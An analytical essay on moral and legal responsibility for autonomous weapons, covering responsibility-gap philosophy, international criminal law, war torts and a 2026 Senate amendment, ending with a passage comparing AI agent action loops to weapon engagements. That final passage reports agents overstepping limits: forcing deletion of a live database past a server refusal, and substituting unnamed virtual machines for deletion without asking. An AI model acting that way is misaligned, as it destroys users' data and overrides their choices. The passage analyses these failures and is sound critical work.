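Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it benefits the others by making a million people five times more likely to die. An unequal reduction makes everybody safer, though some more than others. Simpson and Müller think that good enough robots would do something similar, by removing the danger to the attacker's soldiers and reducing the danger to the enemy's civilians.

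The comparison has to cover all of a force's operations, not just a single strike. If a munition halves the risk per strike but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilians face one and a half times the original risk. Given Ukraine's and Russia's production figures, this seems a realistic worry. Simpson and Müller also admit it is hard to know whether robots would be safer than soldiers in practice.

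Sparrow could object that even if the risk was fair, nobody decided that this driver should die. But the same is true of many artillery deaths, and Sparrow allows that accidents happen in any war. Sparrow's objection is to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. So part of this disagreement is about how often such deaths would occur, which no philosophical argument can settle.

### Is there a gap at all?

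Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that a weapon either is a moral agent or is not. If it is, it bears responsibility, and it may have rights that make sending it to war wrong. If it isn't, the people behind it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. Any remaining harm is a genuine accident. Robillard sees no moral difference between software carrying out a set of decision rules and an office full of workers carrying out the same rules. Robillard also considers talk of a responsibility gap dangerous because it encourages designers and commanders to think that the machine's actions have nothing to do with them.

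Children are a problem for such a sharp division, since they are agents but not fully responsible ones. But a munition that matches shapes is nothing like a child, and Robillard's conclusion seems right for the four variants. People set the stored description, the area and the time, and the munition carried out their decisions, including the careless ones.

A reader's comment under Robillard's post raises the more practical worry that responsibility might exist in principle but be spread so thinly among programmers, officers and officials that nobody could work out how much each one bears. *Find the Gap* (2024) makes the related point that people inside such systems are rarely in positions where those harmed could hold them to account. The driver's family might care more about this than about whether a responsibility gap exists in theory.

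Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to the summary in Danaher (2022), *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that there is no gap whether or not the harm can be traced to a human. If it can, that person is responsible. If it can't, and nobody can fittingly blame the machine, then it makes sense to blame no one, and the demand for a culprit is mistaken. Peter Königs, another sceptic, asked in a 2022 paper why responsibility gaps would be so bad even if they exist. Danaher thinks that some of them are welcome.

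Tigard is right that floods kill people without leaving a gap. But floods don't meet Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which involves a machine doing something for which a human would have been responsible if a human had done it. The army has replaced an analyst, who would deserve blame for carelessly labelling the lorry as a radar, with software that would not deserve blame for the same mistake.

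This is a real change, though not obviously a bad one. If the software makes far fewer mistakes than the analyst did, it would be strange to bring the analyst back to have someone to blame. The change becomes bad if nobody takes over the analyst's duty to notice and correct mistakes.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful control over an autonomous system if it meets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Under the tracing condition, the result must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and that others might rightly blame them for the result.

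In variant D, one of the relevant reasons is that soldiers shouldn't kill civilians, and the relevant fact is that the vehicle is a delivery lorry. The munition responds only to the vehicle's shape, so it fails the tracking condition on a busy road. In an empty valley it could pass, because nothing there calls for a different response. A munition that broke off its attack when it recognised a bus would do better.

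Tracking doesn't necessarily require anyone to watch the weapon, and it can fail even with a person at the console. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a crew, but the crew and the computer together treated a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. Himmelreich describes the tracking account as morally demanding for the weapon, whereas his own definition demands more of the commander, whose order must make the difference in a range of situations.

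Tracing explains why people blame a drunk driver who could barely steer when the car crashed. The driver had control earlier, when choosing to drink. Similarly, the lorry driver's death in variant D can be traced to the activation, if the person who activated the munition understood it. If the manual understated the error rate, responsibility traces instead to whoever supplied the number. Himmelreich points out that, under tracing theories, a commander can be responsible for the particular bombing and not only for the risk. That is closer to what most people would say about officers whose munitions killed someone.

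It is hard to say how much the earlier person must have foreseen. Anyone who drinks before driving knows that it can cause a crash. An engineer who trained a seeker two years before the strike may know that it sometimes confuses trucks but have no idea that an army will use it beside a public road. The officer knows about the road but may not know about the seeker's errors. Each then has only half of the understanding that tracing requires, so the condition is not met even though both are competent. An army can prevent this by teaching the officer about those errors before handing over the weapon. The two conditions are therefore more useful for designing and staffing a system than for assigning blame afterwards, though fielding a weapon that plainly fails them may well be blameworthy.

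### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone even when nobody clearly deserves it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person they blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had very little control. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

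The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over Lieutenant White's death partly fits this description. He had some control over the outcome, since he might have ended the engagement after launch. But the automatic mode, the training and the misleading order were other people's work, and reprimanding him would have fixed none of them.

In variant B, an officer with 90 seconds and a red marker could easily become a crumple zone. The officer's name is on the approval, but the inquiry may not know who chose the software's threshold. Sparrow similarly warned that simply declaring the commander responsible could mean punishing people for things they did not control.

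Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A promise can't make somebody deserve blame for an event they had no way to influence, so the person accepts only accountability. That could still be useful, because a general who expects to answer for every mistaken strike has a reason to ask about thresholds, training and workload, and has the power to change them, which a junior officer at a console usually lacks.

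### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented a version of Sparrow's case to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human named Woods, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

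Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided responsibility differently. The table gives these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | Extra responsibility for a human pilot, compared with the AI | Extra responsibility for a general who sent the AI, compared with one who sent a human |
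|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants blamed the AI pilot less than the human pilot, and they blamed the general more when the pilot was an AI. The average blame for pilot and general hardly changed. Participants were not puzzled by the idea of a responsible machine, although Sparrow expected people to be. They rated EMEX2 above the middle of the scale overall, but the Japanese result was too close to the middle to be sure that it was higher.

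Participants blamed both the AI and the general who sent it, though they blamed the general less than they blamed a human pilot who dropped the bomb. People who believe in a responsibility gap will think the blame on the general was unfair. Those who don't will welcome it but regret the blame on the AI, where it does no good.

Kneer and Christen write at one point that participants partly excused commanders who worked with an AI, but their results for the general show the opposite. They also call their finding consistent with an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in which superiors escaped punishment more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to a person. But on the closest comparison, between a superior who delegates to a machine and one who delegates to a human, the findings seem to conflict. This may be because punishment and moral responsibility are different things,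 or because the settings were very different.

The general only dispatched the aircraft. No participant read about a general who approved the strike or who watched and could veto it, so the experiment can't show how those roles affect blame. Describing EMEX2 as able to take its own decisions may also have encouraged people to blame it.

Research on cars comes closer to supervision. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues described to people crashes in which a person and a computer shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. People put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, and on the human if both had. An officer who fails to veto a machine's mistake might likewise be blamed more than the machine, which would fit Elish's idea.

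### At which stage does responsibility change?

The arguments suggest four answers. Responsibility might change when a machine identifies the target, when a machine selects it, when a person activates a weapon without knowing what it will hit, or never. Applied to the four variants, they give these results:

| Responsibility changes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a machine identifies | No | Yes | Yes, for the individual vehicle | Yes |
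| When a machine selects | Only if the seeker may take a substitute | No | Yes, within the named group | Yes |
| When a person activates without knowing the target | No | No | Partly, as the officer knows the group | Yes |
| Never | No | No | No | No |

Sparrow gives some support to the first answer. A fighter pilot may rely on a display in which software has already labeled other aircraft as friends or enemies, and Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if a label is wrong. The Tornado case was very similar. But an officer who carelessly accepts a label can deserve blame whether it came from an analyst or from software. Machine identification mostly changes who else can be at fault, from the analysts to the people who trained the software, tested it and set its threshold.

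Machine selection seems to matter for blame mainly because it usually leaves people ignorant of the target, although many campaigners draw their line there and it looks like a more natural boundary. If an officer activates a searching munition over a fenced range that contains only a radar truck, while watching the truck, the software selects the target. But the officer knows exactly what the munition will hit and is as responsible as if they had aimed it. A gunner who shells a wood is responsible for the risk to whoever is there, even though no machine selects anything.

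The test of activation without knowing the target handles both of those cases correctly, but a person can fail to know the target in more than one way. The lorry driver can die because the officer in variant B knows which vehicle the munition will hit but is wrong about what it is, or because the person in variant D knows what the munition is looking for but not which vehicle it will hit.

Robillard's position implies that responsibility never passes to the machine, at whatever stage it takes over. That is right about the four variants. People could deserve blame in all of them, but for quite different things:

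| Variant | Who could deserve blame | For what |
|---|---|---|
| A | The officer and crew, and those who built and tested the seeker | Firing with traffic so close, or fielding a seeker that shifts too easily |
| B | The officer, and whoever set the threshold and the pace of work | Approving a strike on this vehicle without a proper check, or making such approvals likely |
| C | The officer, and those who built and tested the munition | Leaving other traffic free to mix with the group, or fielding a munition that cannot tell it apart |
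| D | The person who activated the munition, and those who approved it and supplied its error rate | Exposing every vehicle on the road to a risk of attack |

The list of people changes most between variants A and B, when software replaces the analysts. The responsibility of the person at the end of the chain changes most in variant D, where that person chooses an acceptable error rate instead of judging individual cases. Unlike an analyst or officer who mistakes the lorry for a radar, an official who accepts a 2% error rate has not misjudged any particular lorry, but may have been wrong to accept that rate.

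Anyone later in the chain who examines the individual vehicle and can stop the strike can deserve blame for the strike itself. Nobody does this in variant D, so activating the weapon without knowing the target is the best single answer to the question of where autonomy begins, even though the same sort of people are responsible whether or not the weapon is activated this way. Variant B is an exception when the approval is only nominal. An officer who had no real chance to notice the error hasn't judged the vehicle either, and most of the blame for the driver's death belongs to whoever arranged the work that way.

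Some deaths will remain for which nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved kept the risk low and had good reasons for taking it. Such a death is morally much like one from a stray shell, but only if somebody actually chose the level of risk and so would have been to blame for setting it too high.

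## Legal accountability at each stage

A person can deserve blame for the lorry driver's death without having committed a crime, and a state can owe compensation for it even if none of its soldiers committed one. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, examines the two main bodies of law. Criminal law lets a court punish an individual for a war crime. Under the law of state responsibility, a country answers for breaking its international obligations, whoever inside it was at fault. A machine can't be a defendant under either, so both depend on finding something that people did or failed to do.

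### When the attack begins

Many of the relevant rules apply only to an "attack", so when the attack begins determines whose act a court examines and what that person could have known. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or ...", but doesn't specify when one begins. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but in variant D an hour might pass between activation and strike, long enough for the radar truck to leave and the lorry to arrive.

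The ICRC focuses on activation, which gives an inquiry a human act to examine. This is also fairer to the officer, because the inquiry must judge the decision by what the officer could know at the time, not by what the munition later encountered on the road.

Some duties may start even earlier. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, a term that covers more than attacks. Bo and colleagues point out that this could cover the programming phase, including the work of whoever wrote the stored description of the radar truck.

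The same article requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. In variant D nobody could verify the lorry, so verification had to mean checking the area and the stored description. The duty to cancel is harder to apply because it assumes that somebody can find out the target isn't military, and without a radio link nobody can. A unit might therefore seem to escape the duty by leaving the link out, but a sensible court would ask why it chose that munition when a safer one with a link was available.

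Breaking these duties is unlawful but isn't in itself a war crime. A court can treat a failure to verify as evidence that a commander meant to hit civilians, and a military can punish it as a disciplinary offence.

### What a prosecutor must prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Additional Protocol I includes a similar crime, but it requires that the person act "wilfully" and that the attack cause death or serious injury. The Rome Statute applies even if the attack misses.

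Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets intent and knowledge as the general mental element. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Most of the argument is about two weaker states of mind, recklessness and *dolus eventualis*. Recklessness means seeing a serious risk and taking it without justification. *Dolus eventualis*, a term from continental European law, means foreseeing the harm as a real possibility and accepting it. Negligence is weaker than either, because a negligent person did not notice the risk.

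| State of mind of the person who activates the munition | Crime under Additional Protocol I? | Crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants it to hit a civilian vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| Is practically certain that it will | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a serious risk and accepts it | Probably | Probably not, though lawyers disagree |
| Carelessly fails to notice the risk | No | No, except for some commanders |

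The view that the protocol probably covers recklessness rests on the ICRC's commentary and on the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats it as settled that the Rome Statute excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, citing the ICC's case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Bo and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the provision on attacking civilians uses its own word, "intentionally", which might not set the same standard as Article 30.

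Marta Bo, the SIPRI study's lead author, had already considered what would happen if courts took the more generous view. Her article *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) deals with semi-autonomous weapons and AI-supported targeting, as in variant B. According to the summary in the Asser Institute's *New publication*, she concluded that even *dolus eventualis* would often be impossible to prove, because working with the machine changes what people notice. Automation bias therefore works rather like a defence, since an officer who trusts the software completely does not see the risk and so cannot have accepted it.

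Variant D is different, since the person who activates the munition may have the risk in front of them as a number, such as the 18% chance of a false match calculated earlier for ten vehicles. To reach 99% with the same 2% error rate, the number of passing vehicles would have to be:

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 228

No court has set a percentage for how likely a result must be to count as one that will happen "in the ordinary course of events", but ICC judges have read the phrase as close to certainty. An officer who knowingly takes a one-in-five chance of killing a stranger on a quiet road has therefore probably committed no crime that the ICC could try. The same officer might have committed one on a motorway, where heavier traffic makes a death more likely.

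Even there the charge would be awkward, because the officer meant to hit a radar. The Rome Statute has a separate crime for attacks on military targets that cause excessive civilian harm, but the attacker must know that the harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. One driver's death would be unlikely to meet that test if the radar was militarily important. Also, the damage to the lorry in variant D was not incidental, because the munition attacked the lorry itself.

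Here is how the proof changes across the four variants:

| Variant | What the person meant to hit | What would prove a deliberate attack on a civilian | What remains if that proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The radar | Evidence that the officer really wanted the lorry | Firing with traffic so close |
| B | The vehicle on the screen | Evidence that the officer knew it was a lorry | Approving without a proper look |
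| C | One of three named vehicles | Evidence that the officer knew the lorry had joined them and would probably be hit | Leaving traffic free to mix with the group |
| D | Whatever matched the description | Evidence that the person knew a civilian vehicle was practically certain to match | Accepting a serious risk in advance |

Intent is easiest to prove when someone chose a specific object to attack, because the choice leaves coordinates, an image and an order. In variant B, a prosecutor could show beyond doubt that the officer meant to destroy that vehicle. But the officer thought it was a radar, and under Article 32 of the Rome Statute an honest mistake of fact defeats the charge if it removes the intent. In variant D, the officer didn't choose a particular vehicle and so couldn't have mistaken it for something else. The trial would be about traffic counts, error rates and whether the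 officer had read the manual.

Users may normally assume that engineers and testers did their work in good faith, so an officer who followed a manual with a false error rate has a strong defence. Bo and colleagues add that using a weapon outside its approved conditions can help prove intent or knowledge. A manual that forbids use near civilian roads would make it much harder for the officer in variant D to claim ignorance.

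### Kunduz, 2015

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how little criminal law may do even when people make every choice. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma centre run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. MSF had given American forces the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

US Central Command published its investigation of the hospital strike in April 2016. The intended target was a building the Taliban had seized a few hundred metres from the hospital. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the usual briefing or the no-strike list, and the aircraft's data link then failed. Believing someone had fired a missile at them, the crew moved further out, where their sensors placed the target's coordinates in an open field. They looked for a nearby building that fitted the verbal description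 and found the hospital. The ground commander, who could see neither building, authorised the strike. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody matched them to the no-strike list. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the firing went on for about half an hour in all.

The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. They did not call it a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, one of them a general, received administrative punishments that included removal from command, reprimands and retraining. Nobody faced a criminal trial. The United States offered families about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured, and set aside money to rebuild the hospital. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, which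 never took place because the governments did not consent.

This misidentification was much like the one in variant B, except that a crew made it instead of software. Investigators could name the people who had made each choice, but no one was prosecuted. If a machine had picked the hospital, there might have been fewer people to discipline, but the criminal outcome could easily have been the same.

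Bo (2025) rejects the view that war will always include mistakes for which the law punishes nobody. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends the use of autonomous weapons. She seems right, since states could make reckless attacks a crime in their own law. Bo and colleagues note that some already punish certain war crimes committed through negligence. The Kunduz investigators treated the absence of intent as decisive. Under a recklessness standard, they would also have had to ask whether anyone knew how doubtful the identification was and fired anyway.

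### Failing to stop a weapon

If the munition in variant D has a radio link, an officer could watch it select the lorry and do nothing. This inaction seems worse than an honest mistake, but it may be harder to prosecute. A notice from the Asser Institute describes Bo's work on a similar case, in which a weapon set to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians. Bo examines whether failing to stop it is a war crime.

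Additional Protocol I requires states to act against grave breaches that result from a failure to carry out a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no such general rule because the negotiators couldn't agree on one. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that liability for an omission normally attaches to crimes defined by their result, such as a death that somebody let happen. The protocol defines its crime by result, but the Rome Statute defines its crime by the conduct of directing an attack. The officer who watched might therefore be guilty in a national court that applies the protocol's definition but not at the International Criminal Court.

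The legal difference between approving a strike and failing to veto one affects how a military designs the operator's job. An operator who must approve a strike commits an act by approving it, but when an operator has a veto and doesn't use it, a prosecutor must first establish that failing to act can be grounds for liability.

### Commanders and engineers

Command responsibility avoids some of these difficulties. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" covers negligence, a much lower bar than the one in Article 30.

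Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A munition can't commit a crime because it can't form an intent, and if the person who activated it made only an honest mistake, the commander has no crime to answer for. Some lawyers would treat the weapon as a subordinate. That would close the gap in theory, but it fits badly with the rest of the doctrine because nobody can punish a munition. States also agreed in 2019 that people should not treat these weapons as if they were human.

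Article 28 is easier to apply to a pattern of conduct. If a junior officer keeps activating munitions over busy roads, almost certain that they will hit civilians, and the commander ignores the reports, then the subordinate has committed crimes and the commander should have acted. Bo and colleagues cite the suggestion that a commander might also be negligent for failing to install an update that would make a weapon more accurate. That may well be negligent, but Article 28 would still require a link to somebody's crime.

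Engineers are harder to prosecute for war crimes. The natural charge is aiding and abetting, which under the Rome Statute requires that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who hides a seeker's true error rate usually does so to make sales, not to facilitate a crime. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, and the engineer's work may have ended years before the war began. Fraud or product-safety law may therefore be more useful than the law of war for holding engineers accountable.

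### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The UN International Law Commission's rules require only that conduct attributable to the state breach an international obligation. Soldiers' conduct is attributable to their state even when they exceed their orders. A responsible state must stop the violation, offer assurances against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation.

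State responsibility suits weapons whose effects depend on many people. If the tester, the programmer and the officer all acted for the state, an investigator doesn't have to decide which of them was at fault. A private company's conduct counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. Otherwise, the state may still have broken its own duties, for example by failing to train the users.

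Legal responsibility still requires a breach, and governments disagree about whether harm from a malfunction counts as one. The United States has argued that accidental harm from a malfunctioning autonomous weapon "is not a violation" of the law of war as such. Switzerland has argued that states remain responsible for unlawful harm from their weapons, including harm caused by malfunctions. The protocol prohibits making civilians "the object of attack", and some lawyers read this as covering only deliberate attacks.

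On that narrow reading, killing the driver in variant D might not break the rule against attacking civilians, but activating the munition beside a public road could still break the ban on indiscriminate attacks or the duty to take precautions. A claim about precautions is probably stronger in all four variants, because it depends on what the army did beforehand and doesn't require proof of what anyone wanted.

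Claims of this kind are hard to enforce. They are usually made by one state against another, and the driver's family can rarely bring one itself. A government may decline to pursue a claim, and an international court needs jurisdiction to hear it. Payments like those at Kunduz are generally voluntary and made without admitting legal liability.

### War torts

In domestic law, a driver who injures someone may have to pay damages even if no prosecutor could prove a crime. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed an equivalent for war, which she calls "war torts". In a 2016 article she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations that nobody intended, and that the state using them should pay. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons. States would owe compensation for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts, and war crimes trials would continue.

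The family in the lorry example would then have to show that the state's munition killed the driver, but not what anyone was thinking. The variants would hardly differ. Payment could also change behaviour if the sums were large enough. With ten vehicles on the road, and assuming one death for each false match, the expected cost of activating the munition would be:

- at $6,000 a death: 0.18 × $6,000 ≈ $1,100
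- at $1 million a death: 0.18 × $1,000,000 = $180,000

Closing the road for $20,000 would save an army money if it faced the second figure, but at the first figure, compensating the families would cost less.

One objection is that a rich state might treat payments for dead civilians as an operating expense. This fear is reasonable, but such a state can already kill civilians by mistake and pay almost nothing. The danger would be greater if payment replaced discipline and prosecution, but Crootof doesn't propose that.

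Governments have their own reasons to object. Payment for lawful attacks could look like an admission of guilt, and an enemy might place military equipment among civilians partly to increase the payments. States that respect the system would pay while others ignored it. War also destroys evidence, somebody has to sort honest claims from false ones, and states normally have immunity in each other's courts. Immunity is probably the most serious of these practical problems, because the system would need the consent of the states that expect to pay most.

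Limiting war torts to autonomous weapons, as in the 2016 version, would make agreement easier. But a state would then pay for the lorry in variant D and not in variant B, which would give it an incentive to put a hurried officer at a console to approve every proposal. The 2022 version removes that incentive because the state pays in both cases. Even with compensation, the family would still need an investigation to learn who decided what.

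### The records an investigator needs

Bo and colleagues list several kinds of investigation, from routine assessments after a strike to criminal inquiries, all of which depend on the records that were kept. They think administrative and safety investigations will become more important with autonomous weapons, because the failure may lie in a chain of small omissions rather than in one person's crime.

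| Stage or act | Useful records | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test results, legal review, manual, training | Whether the officer had a true error rate, and who supplied it |
| Activation | Time, area, stored description, latest view of traffic | The risk that the person accepted |
| Search | Sensor coverage, threshold, objects found and dropped | Whether the system missed or discarded warning signs |
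| Identification | Original image, label, software version, age of any database entry | Where the wrong label came from |
| Commitment | The approver's screen, time spent, length of the queue, past refusals | Whether the approval was a real decision |
| Terminal guidance | Seeker video, lost locks, state of the radio link, abort commands | Whether the seeker malfunctioned or took a substitute as designed |

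Good records can show that what people sincerely remember is wrong, as the recordings from the USS Vincennes did. The British government has argued that the recording systems in autonomous weapons might even improve accountability, and the United States has argued something similar.

Recording what software did doesn't fully explain why it did it. A log might show that the munition matched the lorry to the radar without showing which features caused the match. Investigators can partly identify the cause by preserving the image and the exact software version, then rerunning the match with small changes. But the munition normally destroys its memory when it hits, and jamming may stop it from sending any data back first. An army that wants evidence about the last minutes of variant D has to plan before launch how to collect it, and even then may get only the activation record.

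Access to a state's logs is a separate problem, because outside investigators usually depend on the state to share them voluntarily unless the UN Security Council orders it to. For example, the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab school strike by late November. Bo and colleagues conclude that states should not develop or use a weapon whose features prevent an effective investigation.

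### The Kelly amendment

The US Congress has considered writing some of these requirements into law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the Senate's version of the annual defence authorization bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against the bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the Iran war (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

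The committee's text would require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the wording to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The text would turn Directive 3000.09's review process into law and require human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would record failures and near misses.

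The records could help an inquiry more than the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which doesn't identify which human is responsible and wouldn't change what a prosecutor has to prove about intent. The supervision rule might have more effect, since a munition like the one in variant D could hardly comply without a radio link. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would effectively override President Trump's June order to update the directive, by preventing the removal of humans from the kill chain. That is only loosely true, because the text requires people to be able to intervene but apparently not to approve each strike, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

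The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill about a week earlier, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong rules. An undated update from POGO, a Washington watchdog group, describes the bill as "almost done". The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the final text will keep Kelly's provision.

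## How an AI agent's action loop compares with an engagement

An AI agent can now make a mistake much like the munition's in variant D. Asked to delete a test database, it might delete one that fits the description but holds a shop's live orders. In its action loop, an agent reads its situation, chooses a step, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. Parts of this loop correspond quite closely to the stages of an engagement, but an agent can also do things that no munition can.

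### The loop

The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a paper on language models. Some earlier methods had a model reason in writing without looking anything up, and others had it predict actions without reasoning about the larger goal. ReAct alternated reasoning and action, so that each result could inform the next piece of reasoning. In two of its tests, answering questions and checking factual claims, the actions were Wikipedia lookups, so a bad choice wasted a step but did no damage. On these tests, ReAct did better than acting alone and about as well as reasoning alone, and a combination of ReAct and pure reasoning did best.

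Agents in 2026 use the same loop with much more powerful tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it works in OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the computer it is working on.
2. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command.
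3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and replies again. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool request.

The model plans within its replies, so it can change the plan after any result. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The user can interrupt at any time, but otherwise the model judges when it has finished, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains.

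These tasks can be long. The research group METR measures how long a task models can handle on their own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, METR measured 11.3 hours with the model's shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Even the lower figure is longer than a working day, so few users will watch every step.

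Instructions can also get lost. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the program replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed early instructions may disappear. An agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which usually start without the earlier conversation and send back only a summary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that a subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so every task looks authorised. People handling the Minab target could similarly assume that someone before them had checked it.

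### Removing the old test databases

Suppose a developer at a small retailer tells an agent to "remove the old test databases". One of the company's 14 databases, orders-test-eu, was a test database until March, when a colleague connected the European shop to it. It now receives about 200 orders a day, but nobody changed the name.

| Stage | What the agent does | What has happened to the orders |
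|---|---|---|
| Search | Lists all 14 databases, with their names and dates | Nothing |
| Identification | Picks the three with "test" in the name whose structure has not changed for a year, including orders-test-eu | Nothing yet, and one sentence from the developer would correct the list |
| First attempt to delete | Sends the command, which the server refuses because the shop is connected to the database | Still nothing |
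| Adapting, which resembles terminal guidance | Closes the shop's connections and adds an option that forces the deletion | The shop is offline, but its data still exists |
| Commitment | Sends the command again, and this time it succeeds | Every order since the last backup is gone |

The wrong identification causes a loss when the second command succeeds. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 5 p.m., the company loses 15 hours of orders, or about 125. Without a usable backup, it loses everything since March.

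The name was out of date, like the record of the school at Minab, and in both cases a quick check of current evidence would have exposed the mistake. Here, the agent could have checked the date of the latest order. The server's refusal was also evidence, because a disused test database shouldn't have a shop connected to it, but an agent that treats every refusal as an obstacle will miss this.

An AI agent retries before it issues the command that does the damage, so each failure leaves another chance to stop and ask. In terminal guidance, by contrast, a missile homes in after the decision to strike, when it may be too late to call off the strike.

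The developer's instruction describes a kind of object and leaves the agent to find examples, so it resembles variant D, with the whole account as the search area and no time limit. If the agent had listed its three choices and waited for approval, the case would have resembled variant B, though the developer could still have approved the list after glancing at names that all contained "test". *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a real case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

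An agent can act on the wrong object even when the user names each one individually, as the officer named the radar in variant A. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user inside the company authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes, deleted working folders by force, and stopped only after the user objected. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. The agent had replaced the user's choice with its own, as a seeker does when it loses the radar and locks onto a lorry. A precise instruction gives little protection unless the agent has to stop when it cannot find what the user named.

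In a milder example from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

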